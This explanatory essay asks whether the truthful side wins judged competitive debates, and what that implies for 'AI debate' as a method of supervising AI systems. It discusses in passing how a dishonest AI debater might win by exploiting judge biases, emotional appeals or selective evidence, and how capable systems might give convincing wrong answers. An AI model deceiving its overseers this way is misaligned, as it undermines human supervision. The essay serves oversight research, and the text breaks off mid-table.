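# Does the truthful side win judged debates? Evidence from competitive debate and its bearing on AI debate

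## What AI debate asks of its judge, and why competitive debate might be informative

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at the AI company OpenAI. It rests on the assumption that the debater with the correct answer will usually win, even when the judge does not know that answer. Schools and universities have long held judged debates with rules, experienced judges and recorded results, so these are an obvious place to look for evidence, although we can learn much more from them about persuasion than about truth.

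### The 2018 proposal

In AI debate, two systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a person reads the exchange and declares a winner. The judge's instruction can be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One system's win is the other's loss, and developers train both by self-play, in which copies of the same system compete and training reinforces whatever wins. Go programs became superhuman this way. Since the reward depends only on the verdict, training will favour true answers only if the judge does.

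Suppose two AI systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One argues for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins, even though the judge has heard nothing about beaches or the price of flights. A debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. The hope is that when two strong debaters each choose their best arguments, the outcome of that path indicates how the rest of the tree would have gone.

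The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. They illustrate it with a photograph of a cat that only the debaters can see. The honest debater marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar, who must claim the animal is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. But grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar needs another explanation, and the dispute narrows to one pixel, which the honest debater is allowed to reveal. In informal games, the honest player usually won.

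The one formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" involved only software. The judge was a program that recognises handwritten digits from six pixels of an image. When the six pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater each named a digit in advance and then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images.

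There is also a mathematical argument, by analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. In this analogy, the judge is a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. By itself, *H* can settle the problems in the class P. If an adviser may offer one piece of evidence *x* for *H* to check, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1", which make up the class NP, which contains P. If an opponent may then reply with any *y*, the condition becomes "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1", meaning that some opening survives every reply. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable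 with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues offer the example as an analogy, and it assumes perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes. They think experiments are needed to determine whether the central claim holds for human judges.

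### Why the judge knows less

A judge who knew as much as the debaters could answer the question without a debate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives several reasons to expect that supervisors of advanced AI will not be in that position. Whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, may depend on details of both medicine and law, and some questions would take more kinds of expertise than any one person has. Others need more computation than a person can do. People are also biased, and a capable system may give answers that sound right but are wrong in ways nobody notices.

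Judging a debate is therefore easier than finding the answer, but it is still hard, because the judge must follow reasoning they could not have produced and check it against the few facts available to them. Irving and Askell suspect that there is a threshold of judging ability. Judges above it, who give up a bias once a debater points it out, end up more accurate than they would have been alone. Below it, debate makes judges less accurate, because the winning strategy is to play to their prejudices. Irving and Askell offer this only as an intuition, and the threshold may vary by question. The 2018 paper names one specific danger, belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the plain-language announcement of the proposal, concedes that humans "might simply be poor judges".

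Experiments on AI debate usually compare it with consultancy. In consultancy, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) defines it, a single expert argues for one of two answers, the right one half the time, and the judge asks questions and decides whether to believe the expert. A judge who always trusted the consultant, or never did, would be right in 50% of cases. If AI debate does no better than consultancy, adding a second debater has not helped the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, some judged by people and others by weaker AI models, and finds that results so far are mixed.

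### Competitive debate and its judges

In competitive debate, one side supports a motion, such as "This House would reintroduce capital punishment", and the other opposes it. The organisers or a coin toss usually decide who argues which side, so speakers often defend positions they reject. The judge records the decision on a ballot. According to the National Speech & Debate Association's *Judging Debate*, a ballot in American school debating names the winner, awards each speaker points (typically between 20 and 30) and gives the reason for the decision. The points are separate from the result.

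The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) use the British Parliamentary format. Four teams of two compete, two on each side, and they learn the motion 15 minutes before they speak. Experienced adjudicators rank all four teams, so each team also competes with the other team on its own side. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) ran field experiments at four such tournaments. They note in *Self-Persuasion* that organisers assign sides at random and debaters may not research the topic.

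American policy debate is at the opposite extreme in how much debaters prepare. Pairs of students argue one policy question for a whole academic year and arrive with research for both sides. A judge or panel decides who wins.

Public Forum, also American and also two against two, takes a new topic every month or two and is meant for ordinary listeners. *Judging Public Forum Debate*, a guide for its judges, asks debaters to persuade a "citizen judge", whom it compares to a juror. In practice, many judges have no background in debating. A coin toss precedes each round, but under the state championship rules of OSAA, the Oregon school activities body, the winner may choose either the side or the speaking order, so sides are not decided purely by luck.

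In an Oxford-style debate the judge is the audience. It commonly votes before and after the speeches, and the side that gains more support wins. The speakers are often public figures arguing what they believe. (The name can mislead: the Oxford Union's own competition for schools uses the British Parliamentary format.)

These judges differ in training, but most resemble the judge in AI debate in not being experts on the motion. Competitive debaters are also useful to study because an experiment on whether honesty is the winning strategy needs people who are good at winning while wrong. Irving and Askell point out that experts in most fields have practice only in trying to tell the truth, whereas competitive debaters argue for assigned conclusions as a hobby. Michael and colleagues hired 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team as their skilled human debaters.

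Competitive debate differs from the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues in how debaters get their positions and how much they must answer. In the proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. A tournament assigns half the speakers to each side regardless of what they think. Michael and colleagues also assigned the answers, because they needed one debater to be wrong, so their experiment resembles a tournament more than the proposal does. Irving and colleagues also want exposing one flaw to be enough to win, while competitive debaters lose credit for any argument they leave unanswered.

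The most important difference seems to be how much more the debaters know than the judge. A British Parliamentary debater, who has 15 minutes to prepare and can't do research, may know hardly more about the subject than the adjudicator. A policy debater who has read about the topic for a year is closer to the expert envisioned for AI debate.

### Winning, persuading and being right

Three measures are easy to confuse. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, and measuring it requires questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. Persuasiveness is how often a debater wins, or how much a speaker changes listeners' opinions, whether or not the case is true. Truth advantage is how far the honest side's win rate exceeds 50% against an equally skilled opponent, where the honest side is the debater arguing for the correct answer.

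Suppose Ana and Ben debate 200 questions with known answers, and each has the correct side in 100. Ana wins 70 of the debates in which she is right and 70 of those in which she is wrong. She is the more persuasive debater, but her win rate doesn't measure how often the judge is right. The judge picks the correct answer 70 times when Ana has it and 30 times when Ben does, or 100 times out of 200, which is no better than chance.

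With a different judge, the same pair might debate and Ana might win 80 of the debates in which she is right and 60 of those in which she is wrong. She still wins 70% overall, but this judge is correct 60% of the time, in the 80 debates Ana wins when she is right and the 40 Ben wins when he is right. Nobody could tell the two judges apart from a table of wins and losses without also knowing who was right in each debate.

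Equal skill matters because a gap in skill can outweigh the advantage of arguing for the truth. If Ana always argued for the wrong answer, the first judge's accuracy would fall to 30%. Irving and colleagues accept that their method needs debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger liar may say things that the weaker opponent cannot refute. To match the debaters, they propose using the same system on both sides.

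Writers who ask whether debate "finds the truth" often conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether judges reward accurate statements, whether they reward emotional appeal, and whether they reach the correct answer.

The digit experiment shows that a judge can see only true statements and still reach the wrong verdict. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, but the dishonest one won about 11% of the time by choosing which pixels to show. Conversely, a judge who punishes every false statement will sometimes reject the right answer. In 8% of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had been caught in a lie or mistake.

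An emotional appeal tries to persuade by arousing feeling rather than by offering evidence or reasoning, and both sides can use it. In their *Guide to Schools' Debating* (2005), Bailey and Molyneaux suggest that an emotional plea might make a point more effective on a motion to invade Iran, where each side has humanitarian arguments, but they warn speakers to spend seconds on it, not a minute. Judges who respond to such pleas can still reach correct verdicts, but they will be misled if the more moving case is more often the false one.

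Irving and colleagues worry that if a debater makes two points, one of them emotionally convincing, the judge may keep believing the emotional one even after the opponent shows that the other is misleading. But they cite a 2011 finding by Goel and Vartanian that strong negative emotion reduced belief bias. Irving and Askell leave open whether people judge calm, factual debates better than emotional ones.

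### Motions without a known answer

Tournament debates could help answer the last of the three questions, whether judges end on the correct answer, only if someone knew which side of the motion was correct. Almost nobody does, because motions are deliberately chosen so that either side can win. Bailey and Molyneaux tell school debaters that a motion always has arguments on either side and no "correct" answer. In the *Debating and Judging Manual*, which senior adjudicators first compiled for the 2015 world championships, the first item on the checklist for setting motions is that a motion should be "equally winnable" for both sides. (WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021 and has amended it since.) Motion setters should think through how the debate will run, check whether one side's arguments are much harder to rebut, and consider whether the motion is balanced for novices as well as experts.

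A motion on which the truth gave one side an easy win would fail that test, so the selection removes the cases in which a truth advantage would be easiest to see. Organisers aim for an even split of wins between the two sides, so an even split doesn't show that judges are indifferent to truth. Many motions may well have a correct answer, for instance about whether a policy would do more good than harm, but nobody has an answer key for checking the judges' decisions.

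Some claims within a debate can be checked even when the motion cannot. One motion that Schwardmann and colleagues studied was "This house regrets the EU's introduction of the freedom of movement", which no experimenter can mark true or false. They paired it with the checkable statement that more than 35% of UK citizens interviewed for a 2018 Eurobarometer survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Tournament records can in principle show whether judges favour speakers who get such facts right, though this depends partly on what the rules let judges do about a false claim.

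Testing whether judges reach the right verdict requires questions whose answers are already known. Irving and Askell add that the false answer should be plausible, the debaters should know more than the judge, and tone of voice or hesitation should not reveal who is lying. They also recognize a problem that no experimental design can remove, which is that AI debate is meant to settle questions for which there is no other source of truth, and on those questions nobody can measure whether the judge was right.

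## What debate rules tell judges to do about facts

Tournament organisers tell judges in writing what to reward, which shows what they intend a win to measure. In the main international formats, judges decide which side was more persuasive and may not use private knowledge to correct a speaker's facts. In American school debating, a speaker can also lose for fabricating or distorting evidence. Under those rules, judges mostly check whether the speaker reported a source faithfully, so a faithful report of a mistaken source can pass.

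Organisers keep the merits of the case out of the decision because the speakers didn't choose their side. The Centre for Human Rights' *Appendix C Instructions to judges* gives this explanation to judges of one moot court, a mock hearing in which teams argue as lawyers. The judges must score legal analysis and advocacy, so a team may "lose" the argument and still win the session.

Some organisers also bar cases that are too obviously true. A guide for first-time parliamentary judges from CSUN, a university in California, says the team proposing the motion can lose if it defends a "truism", such as that child abuse should be illegal. The team can also lose for a case that needs specialist knowledge, such as that the Air Force should retire the V-22 Osprey because of its flight-thrust ratio, although AI debate is meant to settle technical questions of this kind.

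### The ordinary intelligent voter

At the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC), a team wins by being persuasive about whatever its side has to prove, within the rules. The WUDC manual notes that people differ in what they find persuasive, so results could depend on who is judging. It therefore asks every adjudicator to judge as a hypothetical "ordinary intelligent voter".

This voter reads newspapers often and in depth, but not technical journals, and has no opinion on the motion yet. The compilers suggest picturing a bright student whose degree is unrelated to the topic. The voter can follow a complicated argument once someone has explained it, and doesn't fall for sophistry, deception or logical fallacies. The compilers admit that perhaps no real person is like this.

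The standard limits which facts adjudicators may use. They may use the fact that Russia is a major oil producer, which anyone who follows the news knows, but not details of Iraqi troop movements. If a speaker mentions the Laffer curve (which relates tax rates to tax revenue) without explaining it, an economist on the panel has to discount the point because the voter wouldn't have understood it. Expert adjudicators therefore have to judge with little more factual knowledge than a lay judge, though they can still use their training in how to judge. That brings tournaments closer to AI debate, where the judge also depends on what the debaters explain.

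WUDC defines an argument's persuasiveness by the plausible reasons a speaker gives for thinking it true and important, and by how clearly and powerfully the speaker explains them. The definition doesn't require the argument to be true, so a false claim backed by plausible reasons can count as more persuasive than a true claim given without any. A sentence that gives no reason earns no credit, however well the speaker delivers it.

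Adjudicators should also give little credit to merely emotional appeals. But the rules reject the idea that anyone can assess arguments by cold logic, and they accept an emotional response as a reason if it makes listeners care about an outcome. By this standard, a speaker does better to warn that a policy will push neglected people into life-threatening poverty than to predict more "subsistence level deprivation", because the warning makes it easier to see why the same effect matters. An adjudicator who thinks a speech was irrational rabble-rousing must not reward it just because an ordinary voter would have fallen for it.

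### Claims that nobody answers

Judges at the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) leave it to the opposing side to refute claims. If that side doesn't, any argument that isn't wildly implausible keeps its force. Under the WUDC manual, unrebutted arguments are "still as true in the context of the debate as they were ...".

The instructions about absurd claims are harder to reconcile. The imaginary voter looks beyond what the debaters said when a claim obviously contradicts common knowledge, yet adjudicators must not disregard even a seriously implausible argument if nobody rebutted it. Both can hold if adjudicators count such an argument but give it very little weight, which seems to be the intent. If the other side had no chance to reply, for instance because the argument was new in the last speech, adjudicators may estimate how well it would have stood up to a reply, but only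 as a last resort.

The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC), in which national teams of school students compete, use the same imaginary voter. WSDC's *Judge Training* (2023) gives an example of what a judge must never say. A team claims that the UK produced 1 million electric cars last year, and its opponents don't challenge the figure. The judge, an expert in the field, rejects the argument because the real number is 39,000.

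TWSDC, in notes for adjudicators in the same format, allows a narrow exception. A judge who is a lawyer and knows that the International Court of Justice debunked a team's argument last week should probably ignore that knowledge, unless the decision was extremely well known. Organisers can also attach an information slide to a motion. According to Abril's training slides for World Schools judges, information slides "upgrade" the imaginary voter with specific knowledge. Judges may therefore use a number from the slide.

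World Schools judges mark each speech out of 40 for content, 40 for style and 20 for strategy. WSDC (2020) told them that bad analysis still stands if nobody rebuts it but should get low marks for content. Judges can therefore penalise a poorly supported claim. They are less able to penalise a well-presented falsehood, because the highest content marks go to speakers with "highly relevant and credible examples", and an invented figure can seem to be both. The marks also can't overturn the result, because judges decide who won before they make the marks agree.

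### Evidence rules and average voters

American school debaters often read out quotations from published sources, so their organisers can regulate how they use them. The National Speech & Debate Association's *LD, PF, and Policy Debate Evidence Rules* is a guide for judges of policy debate, Public Forum and Lincoln-Douglas, a one-against-one format. It covers three offences serious enough to stop a debate:

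- Distortion means adding or deleting words so that the author's conclusion changes significantly. Adding words without putting them in brackets also counts.
- Evidence is "non-existent" if the debater can't or won't produce the original, or if the original doesn't contain what the debater attributed to it.
- Clipping means claiming to have read out all of a marked passage while skipping parts of it.

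The penalty for each offense is losing the debate, and a debater who clips also gets zero speaker points. The National Speech & Debate Association serves more than 140,000 students and coaches a year, according to its *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual* (2026), so these rules affect many debates.

A debater who suspects an offence can make a formal protest. The judge then stops the debate and examines the evidence. The accused loses the debate if the judge upholds the protest; otherwise the accuser loses. This deters frivolous accusations but also makes honest ones risky. Suppose a debater thinks there is a 60% chance that the judge will uphold a protest. They do better to keep quiet if they would otherwise have a 70% chance of winning, but to protest if that chance is 30%. Whether a fabrication is exposed may thus depend partly on who is ahead. Debaters can lower the risk by asking to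 see the source before protesting, and the other side has to provide it promptly.

The National Speech & Debate Association's current rules make debaters responsible for "the validity of all evidence they introduce". But the judges' guide lists no penalty for a speaker who accurately quotes a mistaken author. The opponent has to expose that kind of error by argument, as in a parliamentary debate.

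The Ronald Reagan Debate Series is a one-against-one contest for American students. Under the Reagan Foundation's *Official Judge Handbook* for the 2027 season, judges take the perspective of "the average American voter", "not as technical policy experts", and evaluate communication, civility and persuasive leadership. They consider whether a debater supported claims with reasoning and evidence, was persuasive, and used personality and humour well. Debating jargon may cost points, whereas under the foundation's *Competition Expectations* for 2026 it always did. The handbook gives judges no procedure for handling invented evidence. The average voter is more realistic than WUDC's imaginary one but a weaker safeguard, because WUDC's voter by definition doesn't fall for deception.

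### One false statistic under four sets of rules

Suppose the motion in WSDC's electric car example is to ban the sale of new petrol cars. A speaker in favour argues that manufacturers are ready for the ban because the UK produced 1 million electric cars last year, when it actually produced 39,000.

If an opponent in a British Parliamentary debate spots the error, they can stand up during the speech and offer an interjection of up to 15 seconds, which the speaker may decline. Otherwise they must wait for their own side's next speech. Neither side can prove its number, because teams prepare without internet access and may not bring props, so the judge must decide which side gave better reasons for its figure. An opponent who only says "that's false" has given no reason. An opponent who explains how few factories make electric cars, and how many each can build, will probably win the point.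 But a true figure can lose if it comes with no explanation and the false one is explained well. World Schools judges would compare the two figures similarly.

Under the American evidence rules, the opponent can ask for the source. The speaker should have named its author and year aloud and must have a full written citation. If the speaker can't produce the source, or it doesn't contain the figure, the evidence counts as non-existent, and the speaker loses the whole debate if a protest succeeds. If the source gave 39,000 and the speaker altered the quotation, that counts as distortion. But if a newspaper printed 1 million by mistake, the speaker has committed none of the three offences, and the opponent needs better evidence. In the Reagan series, the opponent can raise the matter in a three-minute crossfire or in rebuttal, with printed research on hand. The judge then considers how effective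 and civil the response was.

If nobody challenges the figure, it stands in both international formats. The judge may give it little weight if the speaker never explained why it matters, but is not allowed to supply the missing objection. Under the American evidence rules, a judge can ask to see the source. As the guide is worded, a speaker who can't supply it has used non-existent evidence, even if the opponent noticed nothing. Reagan judges have three minutes for questions, so they could ask the speaker to say more about electric cars. But they are not allowed to ask "gotcha questions" or criticise a debater, which makes it hard to confront the speaker with the correct number.

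Suppose the judge works in the car industry and knows the true number. WSDC's rules explicitly let the argument stand. WUDC's test gives the same result unless any regular newspaper reader would find the claim absurd, and 1 million cars probably isn't absurd enough. The American judge can ask for the source, but the guide gives no grounds for penalising a speaker whose source does contain the figure. The Reagan handbook leaves the matter open, though a judge who took the average voter's perspective seriously would ignore what they knew.

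A judge who recognises a false statistic may therefore still have to credit the argument under the rules, so a speaker's win with one doesn't show that the judge was fooled. Under all four sets of rules, the main protection against falsehood is an opponent who notices it and can explain what is wrong. AI debate relies on the same protection. The American demand for the source also gives the judge something to check without taking either debater's word, similar to the single pixel in Irving and colleagues' example.

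### When may a judge intervene?

Adjudicators disagree about what counts as common knowledge. Muhammadin's *How to Adjudicate Wrong Facts* describes two approaches from Indonesian student debating. Under one, the "average reasonable person" doctrine, a judge may penalise a claim that any generally informed person would know to be false. Muhammadin, then a law student, judged a debate on prenuptial agreements in which the opposition claimed that courts would have no basis for their decisions without such agreements. Muhammadin knew of several kinds of law that a court could apply, but did not use this knowledge in judging the debate because it was specialist knowledge.

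At a 2006 competition, another judge took a broader view of what counts as common knowledge. A team from Sanata Dharma University had said that reducing carbon emissions in just one country would not help to reduce global emissions. Its opponents didn't respond, but the judge penalised the claim on the grounds that an average reasonable person could see it was wrong, and gave this as one reason why the team lost. The team thought the judge had interfered too much. Muhammadin takes no side. The judge's appeal to common knowledge may also have been mistaken, since global emissions need not fall if production moves to other countries.

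Under the other approach, the doctrine of "underlying logic", judges treat a fact as one part of an argument and assess how well the speaker connected it to a conclusion. In the prenuptial debate, the government said that such agreements weren't legal because the couple had not made them within the marriage. The opposition explained that these agreements mostly divide wealth, a private matter that people can settle by any agreement they like. Muhammadin gave the opposition the point for its explanation, which also happened to be closer to the law.

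Muhammadin recommends combining the two approaches, so that a judge steps in only against extreme errors and otherwise compares the reasoning. For example, one team treated it as a biological fact that men are logical and women are not. Muhammadin thinks a judge can dismiss that claim even if the opponents don't challenge it.

Comparing the reasoning can still favour the wrong claim. Muhammadin chaired a debate on whether criminal defendants should have to use lawyers appointed by the government. The government side falsely claimed that the burden of proof in a criminal trial lies entirely with the defence lawyer, so that a lawyer who lies can get anyone acquitted. The opposition replied only that there is also an "opponent lawyer", which is roughly right, since a prosecutor argues the other side. Muhammadin knew the law but still narrowly preferred the government on this issue, because it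 gave a complete argument and the opposition didn't. The tournament's chief adjudicators had agreed beforehand to judge conflicting facts by the logic behind them. Under that policy, the honest side has to supply the reasoning as well as the fact.

### Winning and truth-seeking

Critics of competitive debate argue that it trains people to win, not to find out what is true. Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, argued about this on the EA Forum in response to a debating championship whose organisers wanted to introduce debaters to the movement's ideas. The philosopher Will MacAskill had already called competitive debating "antithetical to the EA approach to reasoning" in 2017. He proposed "anti-debating", in which participants try to reach the truth instead of defending a side.

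The main criticism on the forum was that debaters learn what judges reward and pursue it until it has little to do with good reasoning. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. One critic recalled school debates in which speakers relied on terrible studies because opponents could hardly ever challenge the methods. Other speakers kept an argument obscure until the last minute so that nobody had time to answer it. Competitive pressure has pushed policy debate towards very fast speech, and teams often argue about the institution of debating instead of the topic. The critic thought that a group of friends could make solid progress on a complicated question in an hour, more than they would make in any competitive debate.

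A former judge of British Parliamentary debates replied that the ordinary intelligent voter is hard to exploit in this way. Sophistry doesn't convince such a voter, the former judge argued, so a judge who applies this standard shouldn't reward obscurity or abuse of bad studies. The former judge looked through recent world championship finals and found only one in which speakers came close to debating about debating, and its motion was whether university debating had done more harm than good. In *All of DL's Comments + Replies*, DL also defended British Parliamentary as the most fitting format for the project. The critic watched four British Parliamentary debates at double speed and still saw most of the same problems.

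The reply seems stronger against tricks of presentation than against false facts, because although the voter may be immune to deception in theory, a judge can only resist deception they can detect. A judge can recognise deliberate obscurity from the speech itself. To recognise an invented statistic, they need either an opponent who exposes it or knowledge that the standard usually forbids them to use.

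The former judge also conceded several weaknesses: fifteen minutes of preparation produces arguments with little evidence, judges sometimes reward applause lines despite their instructions, and speakers rarely concede a point even when they are clearly losing it. But debate had also taught the former judge a useful lesson, to distrust a sense of conviction, after hearing much better debaters argue convincingly for a position and others argue just as convincingly for its opposite. That experience is a warning for AI debate, because the honest side has no advantage if skilled speakers can convince the judge of either answer.

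Other participants thought that truth-seeking was too narrow a test, because debating also teaches skills and forces people to justify their values when they argue about which effects of a policy matter most. Both groups relied on their own impressions or those of debaters they had talked to, and neither measured how often judges favoured the better-supported case.

The rules can't show whether the truthful side wins either, since judges may not follow them. WSDC listed the electric-car correction among "common missteps", so its trainers evidently expected some judges to use what they know. WUDC likewise warns adjudicators against completing an argument that a speaker only "got at", a habit it treats as familiar. Judges who quietly discount claims they know to be false would help the honest side more than the manuals allow, while judges who reward applause lines would help it less. Finding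 out which happens more often requires looking at actual decisions, including the reasons lay judges write on their ballots.

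## Tournament results and ballots

The economists Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (*American Economic Review*, 2022) have come closest to testing truth-seeking at real tournaments, although they were studying the speakers, not the judges. They wanted to know whether people who have to argue for a position end up believing it, so they asked debaters about checkable facts before and after each debate. They also collected the judges' scores, but all the judges were adjudicators. The evidence on lay judges is thinner and comes from school ballots and a few comparisons between lay and expert panels.

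### Debaters start to believe their side

Two of the four tournaments were held in person, in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019. The other two, hosted from Amsterdam and London, ran online during the pandemic. Across the four, 473 debaters from 58 countries filled in 4,854 surveys on 19 motions. They had been debating for more than two years on average. The organisers assigned sides at random, so any consistent difference in belief between the sides afterwards must be an effect of the assignment.

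Each debater gave the probability that a statement was true. The researchers had chosen statements that would help one side if true, such as the Eurobarometer statement about British attitudes to the Schengen Area. They rewarded accuracy with a lottery. If a debater reported a probability of *r* per cent, their chance of winning the prize was 1 − (*R* − *r*/100)², where *R* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Someone who answered 70% would win with probability 91% if the statement was true and 51% if it was false. Debaters maximise their chance of winning by reporting the probability they believe.

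Before anyone knew the motion, the two sides held the same beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters on the proposition side (those supporting the motion) thought the facts that favoured it were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that self-persuasion, averaged over all their measures, was about a fifth as strong as in laboratory studies.

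An hour of debate narrowed the gap only slightly, to 5.1 points, and the fall was small enough to be chance. The *Online Appendix for “Self-Persuasion”* (2022) reports that when debaters at the online tournaments answered again the next day, a gap of 4.1 points remained, so they still leaned towards the side they had defended. They had been listening to the other side, since the number of opposing arguments they could think of rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Debate also seems to have moderated their politics. Before the debates, debaters whose political leanings matched the motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts in its favour, and afterwards only 1.4 points.

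Experienced debaters showed a smaller gap before the debate. It was about 4 points among those with more than the median number of years in debating and 10 points among the rest. The gap was similarly smaller among debaters with more past success. But experience didn't reduce debaters' tendency to overrate the chance that teams on their side would win in the other rooms. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference to either bias.

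At these tournaments, a debater's apparent conviction would be a poor guide to who was right, because a random draw had produced some of it. Adjudicators knew about this effect and overestimated it. Those at the online tournaments predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, but the actual gap was 7.8.

The adjudicators, who had no side to defend, also answered the factual questions. Their answers gave them a 69% chance of the prize, compared with just under 66% for the debaters. Under the lottery formula, answering 50% to every question would have given a 75% chance, so both groups were more confident than their knowledge justified. Adjudicators probably couldn't have corrected debaters on many of these facts from memory, even if the rules had let them.

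### Do judges give believers higher scores?

Schwardmann and colleagues also tested whether debaters score higher when they believe in their side. Adjudicators give every speaker a score between 60 and 100. The researchers used a regression to estimate how this score changed with the speaker's alignment, meaning how far the speaker's factual beliefs happened to favour the side they argued, while holding other factors fixed. They adjusted for the motion and compared each debater's scores across rounds, so that generally strong speakers would not distort the result.

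Speakers with more aligned beliefs scored slightly higher. The coefficient was 0.028 for beliefs measured before the tournament, 0.032 for beliefs measured just before the debate, and 0.028 for confidence that one's side would win elsewhere. All three are significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the pre-tournament beliefs runs from about −0.005 to 0.061, so the true effect could be zero.

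Alignment is measured in standard deviations, and one standard deviation of the initial beliefs is about 30 percentage points. Schwardmann and colleagues don't state the units of the score. If they used raw points, a debater whose beliefs were 30 percentage points more favourable to their side gained about 0.03 of a point on a scale that spans 40 points. If they standardised the scores, the gain was about 3% of a standard deviation. Either gain would rarely change who won. The researchers call the evidence only indicative.

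Even a large coefficient would not have shown that judges reward truth, because a belief can align with a speaker's side and still be false. A speaker who regrets freedom of movement might be 90% sure that the Eurobarometer figure for British critics of Schengen was above 35%. That belief is equally aligned whether the real figure was 20% or 40%, but it is badly wrong if the figure was 20%. Across all the questions, the correct answer favoured the proposition about 47% of the time, so debaters who moved towards their own side moved away from the truth roughly as often as towards it. If judges did reward alignment, they may have been responding to conviction or fluency.

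The same data could be used to test whether speakers who know the facts score higher, which is more relevant here than alignment. Schwardmann and colleagues don't report such a test. It would also measure what speakers believed rather than what they said. A debater may use a statistic they think is false, or know the right figure and never mention it.

Outsiders can't run that test from the public data. Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the study and confirmed its main results. They found a gap in factual beliefs of 6.2 points after controlling for initial differences, and 6.9 under another standard specification. But they could not reproduce the analysis of speaker scores, because the original researchers had withheld individual scores to protect the debaters' identities. After reading the code and its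 saved output, they thought the result could be replicated. They suggested releasing the scores with random noise added.

Brunetti and colleagues also found that people arguing for the motion moved 9.3 points towards it between the first survey and the one just before the debate. People arguing against it moved only slightly, also towards the motion. Opponents may still have persuaded themselves, because hearing a motion may make everyone slightly more inclined to believe the facts in its favour, and opponents' self-persuasion may roughly cancel that out. The online adjudicators, who had no side, also leaned towards the proposition, averaging 54.6 on a scale where 50 is neutral.

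### What lay judges write

For lay judges, the most direct evidence is the reasons they write on their ballots. In Public Forum, a league in New York City scans its paper ballots and posts them online for debaters. DebateUS's *What do lay judges vote on?* is a review of 45 of them from one tournament, where the topic was whether South Korea should deploy missile defences. Its author, who works with the league, expected most judges to vote on speaking ability. The results were different:

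| Main reason for the decision | Ballots |
|---|---|
| Whether missile defence was in South Korea's interest | 23 |
| Public speaking, such as confidence and eye contact | 12 |
| Quality of argument, apart from whether the motion was right | 10 |

The author's name for the largest category, "overall truth of the resolution", could mislead, because these judges decided whether the motion was true from what they had just heard. One judge in this group praised the side opposing the motion for having the best-organised arguments, but gave the win to the supporting side because the opponents had left an important point unanswered. The judge could have given this reason whether the point was true or false.

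A coaching site published the review on a page that also advertises a summer debate camp, and the review's author is open about its weaknesses. One person did all the sorting. Some of the judges had experience, and many judged more than one debate, so the 45 ballots aren't 45 independent opinions. Even if they were, the share in the largest category could plausibly be anything from 37% to 66%. The organisers had also told judges to decide on the arguments and to reflect speaking in the speaker points, so it's striking that 12 judges still gave speaking as their main reason.

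The reasons judges write down may also differ from their real ones. The *General Debate Judge Guide* asks judges to record which arguments won the debate. A judge won over by a confident voice can comply by naming an argument that speaker made. Other coaching advice from DebateUS lists eye contact and acting confident, alongside evidence and preparation, among the things that win over lay judges. This advice reflects a coach's experience rather than a count, but it shows that a single set of ballots is weak evidence.

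### What experienced judges' ratings track

*A Factor Analytic Study of the Evaluation of College Debates* (Steinfatt, 1966) reviews early research on the criteria experienced judges use. In 1959 Kim Giffin asked tournament judges which factors influenced their decisions. In order of importance, they named the case, evidence, refutation, analysis, delivery, organisation and language. J. E. Roever compared judges' answers to a similar questionnaire with the criteria they mentioned on completed ballots, and found correlations above 0.90. So judges explain their decisions consistently, but those explanations may not be correct.

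Other researchers tried to infer the criteria from ratings using factor analysis, which finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. In 1964 Fredrick Williams and Sally Ann Webb asked 20 experienced judges to rate the speakers in one high-school debate on 37 qualities. One group of qualities, which included logic, reasoning and supporting material, best predicted the speakers' overall rankings. Webb then collected ballots from 138 school debates and found four groups, which she labelled argument, apparent character, delivery and vocal correctness.

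Steinfatt applied the method to college debates at Michigan State University. Most of the ballots came from a tournament of 14 strong teams whose coaches served as judges, two to a debate. They rated each speech on 30 items and gave each team an overall rating. Steinfatt settled on a solution with seven groups of items, which correlated with the overall team rating as follows:

| Group of items | Correlation with overall team rating |
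|---|---|
| Organisation and clarity | 0.47 |
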